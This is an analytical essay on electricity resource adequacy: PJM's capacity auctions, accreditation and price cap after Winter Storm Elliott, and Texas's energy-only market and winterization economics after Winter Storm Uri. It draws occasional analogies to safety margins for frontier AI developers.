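PJM's worst day for plant failures came during Winter Storm Elliott. Temperatures plunged on December 23, 2022, and by the next morning about 47,000 MW of generation, nearly a quarter of PJM's fleet, had unexpectedly stopped working or could not start. Gas plants accounted for about 70% of the lost capacity. PJM asked the public to save power and avoided rolling blackouts, but neighbouring utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas imposed them.

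PJM's accreditation rule at the time discounted each conventional plant's capacity based on its own record of breakdowns, which is sensible if plants break down independently. Suppose a grid has 1,000 equal plants and each is out of service 5% of the time. If failures are independent, the share out at any moment has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a quarter of the fleet failing together would be nearly 30 standard deviations above average. About a quarter of PJM's fleet did fail together, because the cold froze equipment and disrupted gas supplies at many plants at once. The cold also raised demand.

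The penalties could exceed a plant's capacity revenue for the year. Capacity for 2022/23 had sold for $50 per megawatt-day, or $18,250 per megawatt for the year. The emergencies lasted about 23 hours in total and the penalty was roughly $3,000 per megawatt-hour, so an owner whose plant was unavailable throughout owed more than $50,000 per megawatt. PJM charged owners about $1.8 billion, almost half of the $3.9 billion it had paid for capacity in that year's auction. Owners contested the charges, one company filed for bankruptcy, and a settlement cut the total by about a third.

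A penalty this large should lead owners to insulate pipes and store backup fuel, but only if they expect to pay it. A small company with one plant can lose no more than the plant, and a bankruptcy or settlement reduces what it pays. Even the full penalty rate was far below the $20,000 per megawatt-hour that Cramton and colleagues used as the value of lost load, so an owner stood to lose much less from a failure than customers did.

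Since 2025/26, PJM has based plants' capacity credit on effective load carrying capability, which is the extra demand a grid can serve after adding a plant without becoming less reliable. PJM applies this measure to the next megawatt of each type of plant, so a type gets less credit if its plants tend to be unavailable when the whole grid is at risk of a shortage. An ordinary gas turbine without backup fuel got credit for only about 60% of its rated capacity.

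Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Capacity Accreditation* that setting credits too high hides the risk of shortage, and setting them too low makes the region buy too much capacity. They compared four ways of setting credits in a model built on five years of Texas data. At the same reserve margin, the method that treated future weather as uncertain left the least demand unserved. Averaging over past weather did worse, partly because investors have to choose plants before they know what the weather will be.

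Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) criticize PJM's new method in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells access to the rebuilt model, so it has something to gain from finding fault with the original. Even so, the estimate gives a fair idea of how much money now depends on the credits.

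A rule that paid or required AI developers to keep a safety margin would need accreditation, because someone would have to determine how much protection each test or safeguard provides. PJM at least had decades of records on plant breakdowns, and it still misjudged how its plants would fail together.

### PJM's results since 2024

Five auctions cover the delivery years from 2024/25 to 2028/29.

| Delivery year | Price, $ per MW-day | Reserve margin secured | Met the one-in-ten target? | Capacity bought × price, $ billion |
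|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 20.4% | yes | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 18.5% | yes | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 18.9% | yes | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 14.9% | no | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 14.7% | no | 16.4 |

The final column overstates what customers pay, because suppliers that own plants or hold long contracts do not buy at the auction price.

Several things changed at once before the price jump in 2025/26. PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region* lists about 6,600 MW of plants that had retired or were about to, an increase of more than 3,200 MW in forecast peak demand, and the new accreditation. PJM had also raised its target reserve margin from 14.7% to 17.8%.

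Part of the jump came from the auction rules. PJM was paying some plants under separate contracts to stay open to support the local network, and it did not require them to offer capacity, so the auction bought capacity as if they did not exist. *Comments and Answer of Consumer Advocates*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's electricity customers, estimates the resulting windfall to generators at $4 billion to $5 billion for that one year. PJM now enters some of these plants in the auction at a price of zero.

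PJM's July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, left the region 6,831 MW short of its requirement. It secured a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%, and only about 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 MW the year before. The capacity offered rose by about 3,400 MW, mostly because more existing plants took part and PJM gave existing plants higher credits, which added more capacity than the new plants and upgrades did.

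The price fell slightly, from $333.44 to $325, but both prices were the maximum the rules allowed, so the fall does not show that the market had eased. The maximum fell because PJM sets it per installed megawatt and converts it using a standard plant's accreditation, and that accreditation had risen slightly.

### A price cap in the capacity market

The cap followed the 2025/26 auction. Consumer advocates warned that prices could reach $696 per megawatt-day and total charges $37 billion, according to EUCI's *Consumer advocates from multiple states seek FERC relief from crushing capacity rates*. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, challenged the rules at FERC and settled with PJM in January 2025 on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175. He later said the deal would save Pennsylvanians billions, as quoted in Energy Central's *A freezing summer in Valley Forge*. In April 2026 FERC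 extended the cap and floor to two more auctions to limit volatility and keep outcomes stable while PJM considers a fundamental redesign, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

The capacity market, which was built to offset price limits, now has a price limit of its own. Joskow and Tirole's hold-up problem explains why. Most of the plants that will serve customers in 2028 already exist, and a cap saves voters money immediately.

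PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap and floor, using owners' actual offers. The price was $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 in the zone around Chicago, and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion. PJM would have obtained only about 77 MW more for that money, because almost every plant on offer had already sold its capacity.

That simulation is strong evidence that the cap did little harm to supply in this one auction, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years. PJM acknowledges that owners might have made different offers without a cap, and a developer deciding today whether to start a plant for 2032 cares whether governors will step in again. PJM also accepts in its report that a cap below the demand curve can reduce investment. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, quotes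 Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who feared "an intervention doom loop". Each intervention makes private investment less attractive, and the resulting shortage creates a case for another.

But the cap cannot fully explain the shortage. The price for 2025/26 had no such cap and was above PJM's estimate of the price a new plant needs. The capped prices since then have been even higher, yet few new plants have entered the market.

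### Data centres, delays and forecast errors

Demand has grown faster than developers can build new supply. Large data centres can appear within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission usually take three to seven years, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026). PJM was also behind its auction schedule. It held the July 2026 auction about 23 months before the delivery year, so even a price of $554.72 would have come too late for a developer who had not already started a project.

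PJM's independent market monitor calls data centres the primary reason for recent conditions in the capacity market, as the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) notes in its comments to FERC. The monitor estimates that data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the four auctions from 2025/26 to 2028/29. That would be nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for those years in the table.

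New plants also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. Utility Dive reported that PJM expected to review another 63,000 MW of connection requests through 2026. Even if most of those projects fall through, the rest would be many times the shortfall. The delay undermines the theory behind the auction, since high prices can attract new supply only if new plants can enter the market. State consumer advocates made this argument in a complaint to FERC, saying that generation owners cannot act on the high prices, according to RTO Insider's *Consumer Advocates File Wide-ranging Complaint on PJM Capacity Market*. When entry is delayed, the extra money goes mainly to existing plants. Some of it is still useful, because it persuades owners of old plants to delay retirement.

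Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, attribute the crisis to a drift towards dependence on spot prices, not to a failure of competition itself. Their diagnosis fits the facts reasonably well. A PJM auction guarantees a price for one year, but a developer has to finance a plant that will run for decades. Where long contracts between suppliers and developers are rare, developers have little besides the auction price to guide investment, and a temporary cap makes that price a poor guide.

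The shortage may also be smaller than it looked. PJM's forecast depends on what utilities report, and a data centre developer can ask several utilities for power and build only one site, or none. By November 2026 utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought this could shrink the gap PJM needed to fill from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the analysts are right, most of the July shortfall came from expected customers who would not have arrived by 2028.

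P3 (2026), the trade group for power producers in the region, replies that the smaller auctions exist so that PJM can sell back capacity when expected demand does not materialise. That helps with the surplus megawatts, although PJM recovers only what buyers will pay for them by then. It does not lower the price of the other megawatts, which the inflated forecast has already raised.

The dispute has carried over to the auction for 2029/30, which PJM scheduled for December 9 to 15, 2026. On November 27, consumer advocates in five states asked FERC to postpone it and take large data centres out of the forecast. They warned that an auction is very hard to undo once PJM announces the results. PJM answered that every forecast is uncertain and that this one is not unusually uncertain. FERC had not ruled by December 4.

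### The backstop procurement

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 states asked PJM for an emergency auction to get new power plants built. PJM planned a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the 6,831 MW gap and meant to take offers from September 30 to October 21, but the purchase did not take place.

On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess", according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. The federal energy department supported FERC's recommendations and wanted large new users to pay for the plants that serve them, as set out in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). PJM filed a new version on October 29, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*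 (2026) gives its terms:

- Developers would submit offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM would announce the winners on May 10.
- Contracts would last up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day.
- Retail suppliers would pay according to the growth of large customers between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29.
- PJM would recalculate the target and subtract any new supply that large users had arranged for themselves.

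The maximum of $555 is almost exactly the price that PJM's simulation produced without the cap. The backstop would thus pay new plants about the uncapped price, while existing plants would still receive $325. Buying the full 6,831 MW at $555 would cost customers about $1.4 billion a year, compared with $13.3 billion for lifting the cap and paying every plant the higher price.

The 15-year contract may matter more than the price, since it removes the risk that kept developers away from one-year payments. But it also gives developers a reason to skip future ordinary auctions, because one who expects another backstop in three years would be unwise to build for $325 now. California has been in a similar position, where a regulator ordered new capacity because the standing mechanism did not bring in enough of it in time.

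### Overbuying, market power and the cost of shortages

For most of the market's life, critics have accused PJM of buying too much capacity, and they have a point about the quantities. In every auction for 2018/19 through 2024/25, the region secured more than its target, sometimes by more than six percentage points. But the surplus was cheap, because the sloping demand curve lowers the price as the amount of capacity rises. All the capacity bought for 2024/25 cost $2.2 billion.

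Whether owners used market power is harder to settle. Failing the three-supplier test shows that they *could* raise prices by holding capacity back, so PJM limits their offers. In July 2026, owners failed to offer about 280 MW they were obliged to offer, down from about 1,000 MW a year earlier. Both amounts are small compared with the shortfall. The cap also reduces the incentive to hold a plant back, since doing so cannot raise a price that is already at its maximum. The large transfers from customers to owners since 2025 can be explained without manipulation, because supply was short, nobody could add to it in time, and every plant received the same price as the last one needed.

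Defenders of capacity markets answer that a shortage costs far more than a surplus. But at today's price of $325 per megawatt-day, a megawatt costs about $118,600 a year. If lost load is valued at $20,000 per megawatt-hour, that megawatt must prevent about six hours of blackout a year to pay for itself, while the one-in-ten standard allows only about 0.3 hours a year. For ordinary shortages, the last few thousand megawatts therefore cost more than they are worth.

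Accounting for storms changes the result. In the winter of Storm Elliott, PJM's reserve margin was about five points above its target, a surplus of roughly 7,500 MW. On the generous assumption that 7,500 MW of customers would otherwise have lost power for all 23 hours of the emergency, the surplus prevented about $3.5 billion of losses. It cost about $137 million that year, at $50 per megawatt-day, so it would have been worth buying even if such a storm came only once in 25 years. At $325 per megawatt-day, the same surplus costs about $890 million a year and is worth buying only if such a storm comes about every four years.

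PJM has little room for complacency. On the evening of July 2, 2026, a heatwave nearly forced it to call on backup generators under a federal emergency order, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), even though it had met its target for that delivery year. But the value of a spare plant depends mostly on how often extreme weather disables many other plants at once, and PJM and its critics have only a handful of such events from which to estimate that value.

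## Texas and the underinsurance of rare disasters

Texas runs the only energy-only market in the United States. In February 2021 it allowed wholesale prices of up to $9,000 per megawatt-hour, nine times the cap that Joskow had found in most organised American markets, and its reserve demand curve let prices climb before anyone lost power. A week of cold weather that month still shut down almost half of the state's generating capacity. If low price caps were the main cause of underinvestment, Texas's power plants should have been among the best prepared in the country.

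### Winter Storm Uri

Temperatures began to fall on February 10, and by February 14 and 15 electricity demand had risen from about 40,000 MW to more than 70,000 MW (Gruber, Gauster et al., 2021, *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky*). The system operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had underestimated demand by about 9,600 MW in its most extreme winter scenario, according to *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes et al., 2021), a University of Texas report partly funded by the state's electricity regulator.

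Plants of every kind then failed within a day.

| Plant type | MW out of service at noon, February 14 | MW out of service at noon, February 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| Wind | 14,600 | 18,300 |
| Coal | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 1,300 |
| Solar | 500 | 1,100 |

The wind figures overstate the loss because they include each idle turbine at its full rating. King and colleagues also estimated how much the idle turbines could have produced in the actual wind, and that amount fell from 9,070 MW to 5,020 MW over the same 24 hours. Gas plants made up most of the new failures.

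At the worst point, owners blamed the weather for about 30,000 MW of outages, fuel shortages for 6,700 MW and faulty equipment for 5,600 MW. Some plants stopped at temperatures above the minimum their owners had said they could handle.

The freeze also reduced the gas supply. Dry gas production at a sample of 27 processing plants fell by 85% between early February and February 16, and gas companies were cutting deliveries to some power plants days before the blackouts. The blackouts threatened to worsen the gas shortage. King and colleagues found that 67 sites in the power plants' fuel supply chain had signed up for an ERCOT program that would cut their power in an emergency.

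Early on February 15, ERCOT began disconnecting customers to prevent a network collapse. It planned to rotate the blackouts, but so much capacity was missing that many homes had no power for days. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the shortage lasted 107 hours, reached 24,000 MW at its peak and left 1.19 million megawatt-hours of demand unserved. Cramton (2022), in *Fostering Resiliency with Good Market Design*, puts the number of people who lost power at 4.5 million.

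The state health department counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold. Energy Innovation's *Lessons from the Texas Big Freeze* quotes an estimate of more than $90 billion in economic damage. Dividing that by the unserved demand gives about $76,000 per megawatt-hour, over eight times the $9,000 price cap. The true figure is lower, since the cold would have done some of the damage even with the power on, but a four-day blackout in freezing weather clearly costs people more than $9,000 per megawatt-hour. So a cap that is reasonable for a two-hour shortage in August was probably too low for this blackout.

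### The warnings of 1989 and 2011

Cold weather caused blackouts in Texas in December 1989 and February 2011. After the 2011 storm, federal investigators wrote that many generators had not kept up the precautions recommended after 1989. Texas then asked generators to report on their winter preparations but set no minimum standard.

The 2021 storm did several times more harm to the power supply than either of its predecessors, although it did not set temperature records in many parts of the state. It stood out for its length. Gruber and colleagues calculate that a cold spell this long comes once in 141 years. But 1951 and 1989 were colder, and the weather of 1989 would have left the 2021 grid short by 980,000 megawatt-hours, about 70% of the shortfall estimated with the same model for 2021.

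### What winterization was worth

Winterization means protecting equipment against cold, such as by insulating and heating pipes and instruments. To test whether it would have paid, Gruber and colleagues simulated the 2021 grid under the weather of the previous 71 years. They estimated demand from temperature, and plant failures in each earlier cold spell from the temperatures at which plants had failed during Uri. The simulation produced nine severe shortages, including Uri.

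They then drew random 30-year periods from those years. The periods averaged 2.55 million megawatt-hours of shortage. Avoiding all of it is worth $11.74 billion, at $9,000 per megawatt-hour and a 5% annual discount rate.

Winterizing gas plants together with the wells that supply them costs about $450 million per gigawatt (1,000 MW). The first gigawatt avoids $980 million of losses and the eleventh avoids $520 million, because each extra gigawatt has fewer shortages left to prevent. The work pays for itself up to the 13th gigawatt. Coal plants and wind turbines cost much less to winterize, since they have no gas wells to protect, and winterizing all the coal and wind capacity that failed would pay for itself.

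Leaving 2021 out of the data lowers the total only to $9.24 billion, so the result does not depend on hindsight about Uri. But it is sensitive to the temperature at which plants fail. If plants can operate at temperatures 3°C lower, the simulated shortages shrink to less than a third, and if the value of winterizing shrinks in proportion, winterizing even the first gigawatt of gas capacity is worth less than $450 million.

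Carnegie Mellon University's *How Texas electricity regulators can use markets* gives a higher cost, about 8% of the cost of supply. Texans were using roughly 380 million megawatt-hours a year, so at a wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, 8% comes to about $1.2 billion a year. The shortages in Gruber and colleagues' model average 85,000 megawatt-hours a year, so preventing them is worth that much only if lost load costs customers more than about $14,000 per megawatt-hour. That figure is easy to believe after a blackout like Uri, but it is more than the market would have paid.

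Even on the favourable figures, the investment is risky for the company. The 68% range for the avoided loss runs from half the average to double. With severe shortages in nine years out of 71, an owner has about a 51% chance of seeing none in five years and a 26% chance of seeing none in ten. In the simulations, 1.7% of 30-year periods had no severe shortage.

### Risks that nobody could sell

In 2022 Mays, Craig and colleagues offered an explanation of why markets like Texas's invest too little in protection against rare events even when prices are right. Their explanation assumes that investors are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a smaller certain profit to a larger uncertain one, and that they cannot sell all of their risk to someone else.

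Suppose a storm strikes once in eight years, about the rate in Gruber and colleagues' model, and holds the price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour for 60 hours. Winterizing a plant costs its owner $30,000 a year per megawatt, or roughly $450 million per gigawatt spread over 30 years at 5%. Leaving fuel aside, each winterized megawatt earns $540,000 in a storm, or $67,500 a year on average, so the work is worth doing. But in seven years out of eight the owner spends $30,000 per megawatt and gets nothing for it, while a rival who skipped the work reports a higher profit. A bank that wants its interest every year will not lend against revenue that comes about once in eight years.

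A retail supplier faces the opposite risk. It has promised its customers a fixed rate, so each megawatt they use during the storm costs it $540,000. Suppose it pays the plant $45,000 a year per megawatt and receives electricity free during storms. The plant now makes a guaranteed $15,000 a year, and the supplier has replaced an average cost of $67,500 with a fixed one of $45,000. Both are better off, and the plant gets winterized. Neither company still bears the risk, because the plant's windfall in a storm would have been the supplier's loss.

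In *Missing Money and Missing Markets*, Newbery (2015) calls the lack of such contracts a missing market. A plant's revenue could be high enough, but generators and their lenders cannot count on it. In the European markets he studied, electricity traded in volume only about a year ahead, while a peaking plant takes two to four years to build and then has to earn money for decades. He extends the idea to politics, since no government sells protection against its own future rule changes.

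Retail suppliers in Texas had another reason not to buy contracts. Suppose the supplier in the example serves 100 MW of customers and has $10 million of capital. If it has no contract, a storm costs it $54 million, but it goes bankrupt after losing its $10 million, and others bear the remaining $44 million. Its own average loss is therefore $1.25 million a year, so it will not pay $4.5 million a year for the contract. A competitor that buys the contract has to charge more and loses customers in years without a storm.

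This mechanism does not depend on a price cap, so it could apply to frontier developers even though the missing-money problem does not. An AI company, like a retail electricity supplier, cannot lose more than it owns.

Blackouts weaken the incentive further, because a supplier does not have to buy power for customers the operator has disconnected and does not pay for their frozen pipes or spoiled medicine.

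The aftermath of Uri fits this account fairly well. King and colleagues list inadequately hedged suppliers among the main financial losers, along with generators whose plants had failed. Many companies defaulted on what they owed ERCOT, the intermediary between buyers and sellers, and King and colleagues expect that customers may be paying for those defaults for many years. But the losers also included city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which belong to their customers and cannot easily abandon their debts. Limited liability is a poor explanation for their lack of cover, and they probably did not expect such a storm.

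### Gas supply, foresight and the price order

Much of the failure took place outside the electricity market. The Public Utility Commission of Texas regulates electricity, while the Railroad Commission regulates gas, and contracts between power plants and retail suppliers cannot keep gas wells from freezing. But this mostly raises the same puzzle in another industry. The price of gas in Texas rose from less than $10 per million British thermal units to more than $400, and the companies that could still deliver made windfall profits. Gas producers faced no $9,000 cap, yet they had not winterized either. This is evidence against the view that price caps were to blame, and it is consistent with the idea that companies discount rare windfalls.

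The enrollment of 67 gas sites in the emergency program was a separate problem. Someone should have checked the list of participants, and better incentives for investors would not have led anyone to do so.

Poor foresight is harder to separate from risk aversion, because both lead to unprepared plants. A commentary in Utility Dive cites an estimate that frozen wind turbines would have recovered the cost of winterization ten times over in Uri alone, and suggests ignorance of the odds or "a failure of imagination" as possible reasons for the neglect. Even if a storm like Uri comes only once in 71 years, a turbine that lasts 30 years would earn back about four times the cost on average, before discounting. Only an extremely cautious investor would refuse that, so for wind farms ignorance is probably the better explanation, unless the owners had sold their output at prices that left them no windfall.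 The plants that failed above their declared minimum temperatures are also evidence of ignorance, because their owners believed they were ready.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If owners misjudged the odds, they should have learned from Uri, and the market might have corrected the problem without intervention. If they understood the odds but could not sell the risk, any improvement after the storm would have faded once a few mild winters had passed. Texas required winterization within months, before it could become clear which explanation was right.

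On February 15, during the storm, the market price fell to about $1,200 while ERCOT was cutting off some 10,000 MW of customers, because the pricing rules treated the disconnected customers as a drop in demand. The Public Utility Commission ordered the price up to $9,000. It also suspended a rule meant to lower the price cap once generators had earned a certain amount that year. The rule set the new cap at the greater of $2,000 and 50 times the price of gas, so with gas at $400 it would have been $20,000, more than double the normal cap.

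The order raised prices, so it cannot explain why plants had not prepared. But it shows that, without intervention, the market did not sustain the price investors were supposed to rely on in the hours that mattered most. An owner who had studied the pricing rules before the storm might reasonably have expected less than $9,000.

### Whether a capacity market would have helped

In February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, expected to have 62,000 MW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity, which would have been enough, but 25,400 MW of it failed. Covering the peak shortage of 24,000 MW with more plants that failed at the same rate would have taken about 41,000 MW of new capacity, which would have cost $3.3 billion a year at $80,000 per megawatt-year. Winterizing the 20,100 MW of gas capacity that failed would have had a one-time cost of about $9 billion.

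A capacity market that only counted plants would therefore have bought the wrong thing. Steady capacity payments might have helped owners finance winterization, and penalties would have punished those whose plants failed. But a plant that froze during Uri was already giving up $9,000 for every megawatt-hour it could not sell, about three times the penalty that failed to keep PJM's plants running in Winter Storm Elliott. The two system operators bordering ERCOT, which both have capacity requirements, also cut customers off during Uri, though on a smaller scale. However, the cold there was less extreme relative to what their plants were built for, and they could import power, so the comparison is not strong evidence either way.

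Newbery favours contracts but thinks capacity auctions tend to buy too much, because the operator is blamed for blackouts but does not pay for the capacity, and the minister who sets the quantity fears bad press. For Britain's first auction, in 2014, the operator assumed that no power would arrive from abroad in an emergency, although the undersea cables could carry 3,750 MW. Newbery put the possible cost at £1.3 billion a year for 15 years. Buying too much also lowers future energy prices, so a remedy for missing markets adds to the missing money, and every later auction has to pay plants more to cover their costs.

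### What Texas changed

In 2021 the Texas legislature required power plants, and the gas facilities most important to them, to prepare for severe weather. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million a day. That is modest during a storm, when a 100 MW plant that stops for a day already forgoes $21.6 million at a price of $9,000 per MWh. The rule matters in mild years, when prices give owners no reason to insulate their equipment but inspectors can still check it.

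Winter Storm Fern tested the new rules from January 23 to 26, 2026. ERCOT declared only a local transmission emergency and did not order rotating outages, according to slides by its director of resource adequacy, published by Texas RE (2026), which enforces reliability standards in the state. About 10,000 MW of gas and coal capacity failed, less than a third of the figure for Uri, and The Cannon's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1* credits the weatherization rules. This is encouraging, but ERCOT expected 10,000 MW to fail in a typical winter storm, and Uri was not typical. The grid had also changed in other ways, including the growth of batteries, which delivered up to 10,211 MW in May 2026. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a think tank, had already warned against treating the absence of widespread outages since 2021 as evidence of safety.

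The commission also lowered the price cap from $9,000 to $5,000, starting in 2022. This protects customers from another week of $9,000 power, but it weakens generators' incentive to prepare. At $5,000, the first gigawatt of gas winterization in Gruber and colleagues' calculation avoids about $540 million of losses instead of $980 million, and the eleventh avoids about $290 million. Only the first four or five gigawatts would still be worth $450 million each. The lower cap also supports Newbery's point about politics, because investors who had prepared for Uri and profited from it would have seen the maximum price in the next shortage cut by 44%.

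In 2023 Texas voters approved a state fund that offers 20-year loans at 3% interest to companies building power plants that can run on demand. The loans fill one of the gaps Newbery describes by moving part of the risk to the state, since private lenders will not lend for that long when repayment depends on spot prices.

The commission adopted a reliability standard in August 2024, which ERCOT (2024) sets out as three tests of a simulated grid:

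- Shortages may occur no more than 0.1 times a year on average.
- No shortage in any simulation may last 12 hours or more.
- No shortage may be larger than the amount that utilities can safely rotate among customers.

The one-in-ten standard limits only how often shortages happen, so it counts a one-hour shortage the same as Uri. Uri lasted about nine times as long as the duration test allows.

Setting a reliability standard does not fund the plants needed to meet it, and Texas has struggled to decide who should pay for them. The commission had been designing a performance credit mechanism, under which retail suppliers would pay more to generators that committed to being available when the grid was tight. Lawmakers, worried about electricity bills, limited its cost to $1 billion a year. Spread over 80,000 MW of plants, that is $12,500 per megawatt per year, less than a sixth of the annual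 cost of owning a peaking plant. Studies by ERCOT and the independent market monitor found that the scheme would add about 780 MW, compared with the 10,000 MW needed to meet the standard. The commission shelved it in December 2024, as the Texas Tribune reported.

Smaller programs have taken its place. In July 2026 the commission approved a new reserve service that pays plants to stand by for evenings when demand exceeds the forecast or wind and solar fall short. Some generators voted against it in committee because they wanted it to serve the reliability standard as well as daily operations. Another program, due by December 2027, will reward new plants for being available in certain peak hours and penalise them if they fall short, according to ERCOT (2026). Texas still calls its market energy-only, but it is adding payments for availability through these small programs.

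ERCOT was due to carry out its first assessment against the new standard in 2026 but could not settle on a demand forecast. Its usual method gave 368,000 MW of potential demand, compared with a peak of 77,822 MW in May 2026, and few people in the industry found the forecast credible. In June the commission told ERCOT to count only large projects that had passed a screening process, which delayed the assessment (ERCOT 2026, monthly bulletin). In August officials said a pause on new data-centre connections could affect the forecast and the assessment again (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

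### Forward contracts

Mays and colleagues suggest requiring retail suppliers to sign contracts with generators. If suppliers go without protection because bankruptcy is cheaper, this rule would make them buy it, and careful suppliers would no longer lose customers to competitors that go without.

A forward contract for energy also gives a plant's owner a strong reason to keep the plant working. Suppose the owner has sold 100 MW in advance at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the plant runs, the owner delivers the power and collects that price. If it breaks down during a shortage, the owner has to buy the missing power at the market price. At $9,000, the owner loses $8,950 on every megawatt-hour, and the retail supplier's customers bear none of that loss.

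Shu and Mays (2022), in *Beyond capacity*, compared this kind of forward contract with the kind implicit in a capacity market. In their model, risk-averse investors decide how much to build before they know which of 400 scenarios for fuel costs, demand, and wind and solar availability will occur. When investors and suppliers could trade three contracts, each suited to one type of plant, the result was close to the best possible. Forcing suppliers to buy the capacity-style contract instead reduced the total benefit by $389 million to $1,044 million, with larger losses when investors were more risk-averse. When only one type of contract was available, the forward contract cost less than the capacity-style one for similar reliability and gave customers much steadier prices.

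The forward contract in the model follows a proposal by the economist Frank Wolak. Sellers promise a total quantity of electricity at a fixed price, and that quantity is divided among hours afterwards to match customers' actual use. The sellers therefore bear the risk that demand surges on a freezing night. Companies with many types of plant can bear that risk more easily than companies with one, so Shu and Mays expect the design to encourage generators to merge, which would make it easier for them to raise prices.

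The model excludes bankruptcy, which was a large part of the problem in Texas. A company that owns a single 100 MW plant, sells all of its output forward and then freezes for 60 hours owes $53.7 million. If the company is worth less than that, it can default, just as an unhedged retail supplier can. Shu and Mays acknowledge this risk and note that a contract makes the generator responsible for its fuel but does not ensure that gas is delivered. Mays (2022) concludes in *Volatility and Risk Management in Low Carbon Power Markets* that financial contracts need to be combined with measures that make plants less likely to fail. Regulators can demand collateral, which ties up money and raises the price of the contract, or they can inspect the plants. Texas chose inspection, which works even when owners have not anticipated such a storm.

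### Insurance against outages

Contracts between generators and suppliers still don't compensate customers who lose power. The other remedy Mays and colleagues discuss is to compensate customers for electricity they wanted but did not get. If suppliers owed $9,000 for each megawatt-hour their customers missed, a blackout would cost them as much as a price spike, giving them a reason to pay for winterized plants.

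For Uri the bill would have been about $10.7 billion, or about $2,400 for each of the 4.5 million people affected. On Gruber and colleagues' average, the expected cost is about $765 million a year, or $29 for each of the 26 million Texans on the grid. Many people would probably buy insurance at that price, but they would all claim in the same week. A car insurer can pay for this month's crashes out of this month's premiums. A blackout insurer has to keep billions of dollars ready for a storm that may not come for 20 years, and investors expect a return on that money in the meantime.

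Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management*, stress that compensation does not in itself reduce the physical risk. Insurance prevents damage only if the insurer can observe precautions and charge less to those who take them. Insurers can inspect a power plant, so this might work for generators that insure against failing to deliver. It would not work for insurance sold to households, because they cannot keep a gas plant from freezing. Huang and colleagues find little empirical evidence on how insurance changes decisions in power systems.

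An insurer of households would have to pay power plants to winterize and, like a retail supplier that pays for spare capacity, would share the benefit with its rivals. Only a single insurer covering the whole grid would get the full benefit of its spending. Much like the utilities that Texas broke up, it would have a monopoly, a duty to prepare for rare shortages and the right to charge everyone for that preparation.

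## Network collapse and mandatory reliability standards

In February 2021, ERCOT kept the Texas grid running by disconnecting customers, and it still supplied about three-quarters of expected demand. Its chief executive said afterwards that the grid had been minutes from a high risk of complete failure. Restarting every power plant after a complete failure could have taken weeks, during which even the plants that had prepared for the cold would have been unable to sell electricity.

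Scarcity prices, capacity payments and forward contracts reward a plant for working when power is short, but only if the network can still carry the power to customers.

### Mattresses and mad cows

Joskow and Tirole use a comparison to distinguish two events that customers experience in much the same way. When a mattress maker goes out of business, its customers may wait longer for a mattress, but rival makers lose nothing and may gain sales. In contrast, a farmer whose cows catch mad-cow disease can ruin the beef market for every other farmer.

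In a rolling blackout, one plant's breakdown makes power from the others more valuable. At a price of $20,000 per megawatt-hour, a 100 MW plant that still runs earns $2 million an hour. In a network collapse, protective equipment disconnects working plants along with the broken one, so the same 100 MW plant earns nothing until engineers have restored the grid around it.

Market prices do not reward anyone for preventing a collapse. The company whose plant or power line starts one loses its own sales but does not compensate others for their losses. A company that has prepared well cannot collect a high price afterwards, because no power is being traded. Raising the price cap would not help, and neither would a contract for power that the grid cannot deliver.

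For frontier AI, the corresponding question is whether one developer's disaster would send customers to its rivals or damage them all.

### How much to hold in reserve

System operators guard against collapse with operating reserves, which are standby plants that can reach full output quickly, some within ten minutes and others within thirty. These reserves and the plants that correct small moment-to-moment fluctuations together take up capacity equal to roughly 10% to 12% of demand.

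In Joskow and Tirole's model, the operator has to schedule plants before it knows which of them will work. To serve demand of *d* megawatts, it schedules (1 + *r*) × *d*, where *r* is the reserve ratio. A share λ of the scheduled capacity then turns out to be available. If that is less than demand, the whole grid goes down and nobody gets any power:

collapse if λ < 1/(1 + *r*).

With demand of 40,000 MW and a reserve ratio of 10%, the operator schedules 44,000 MW of capacity. The grid collapses if more than 4,000 MW of that capacity fails at once, leaving less than about 91% of it working.

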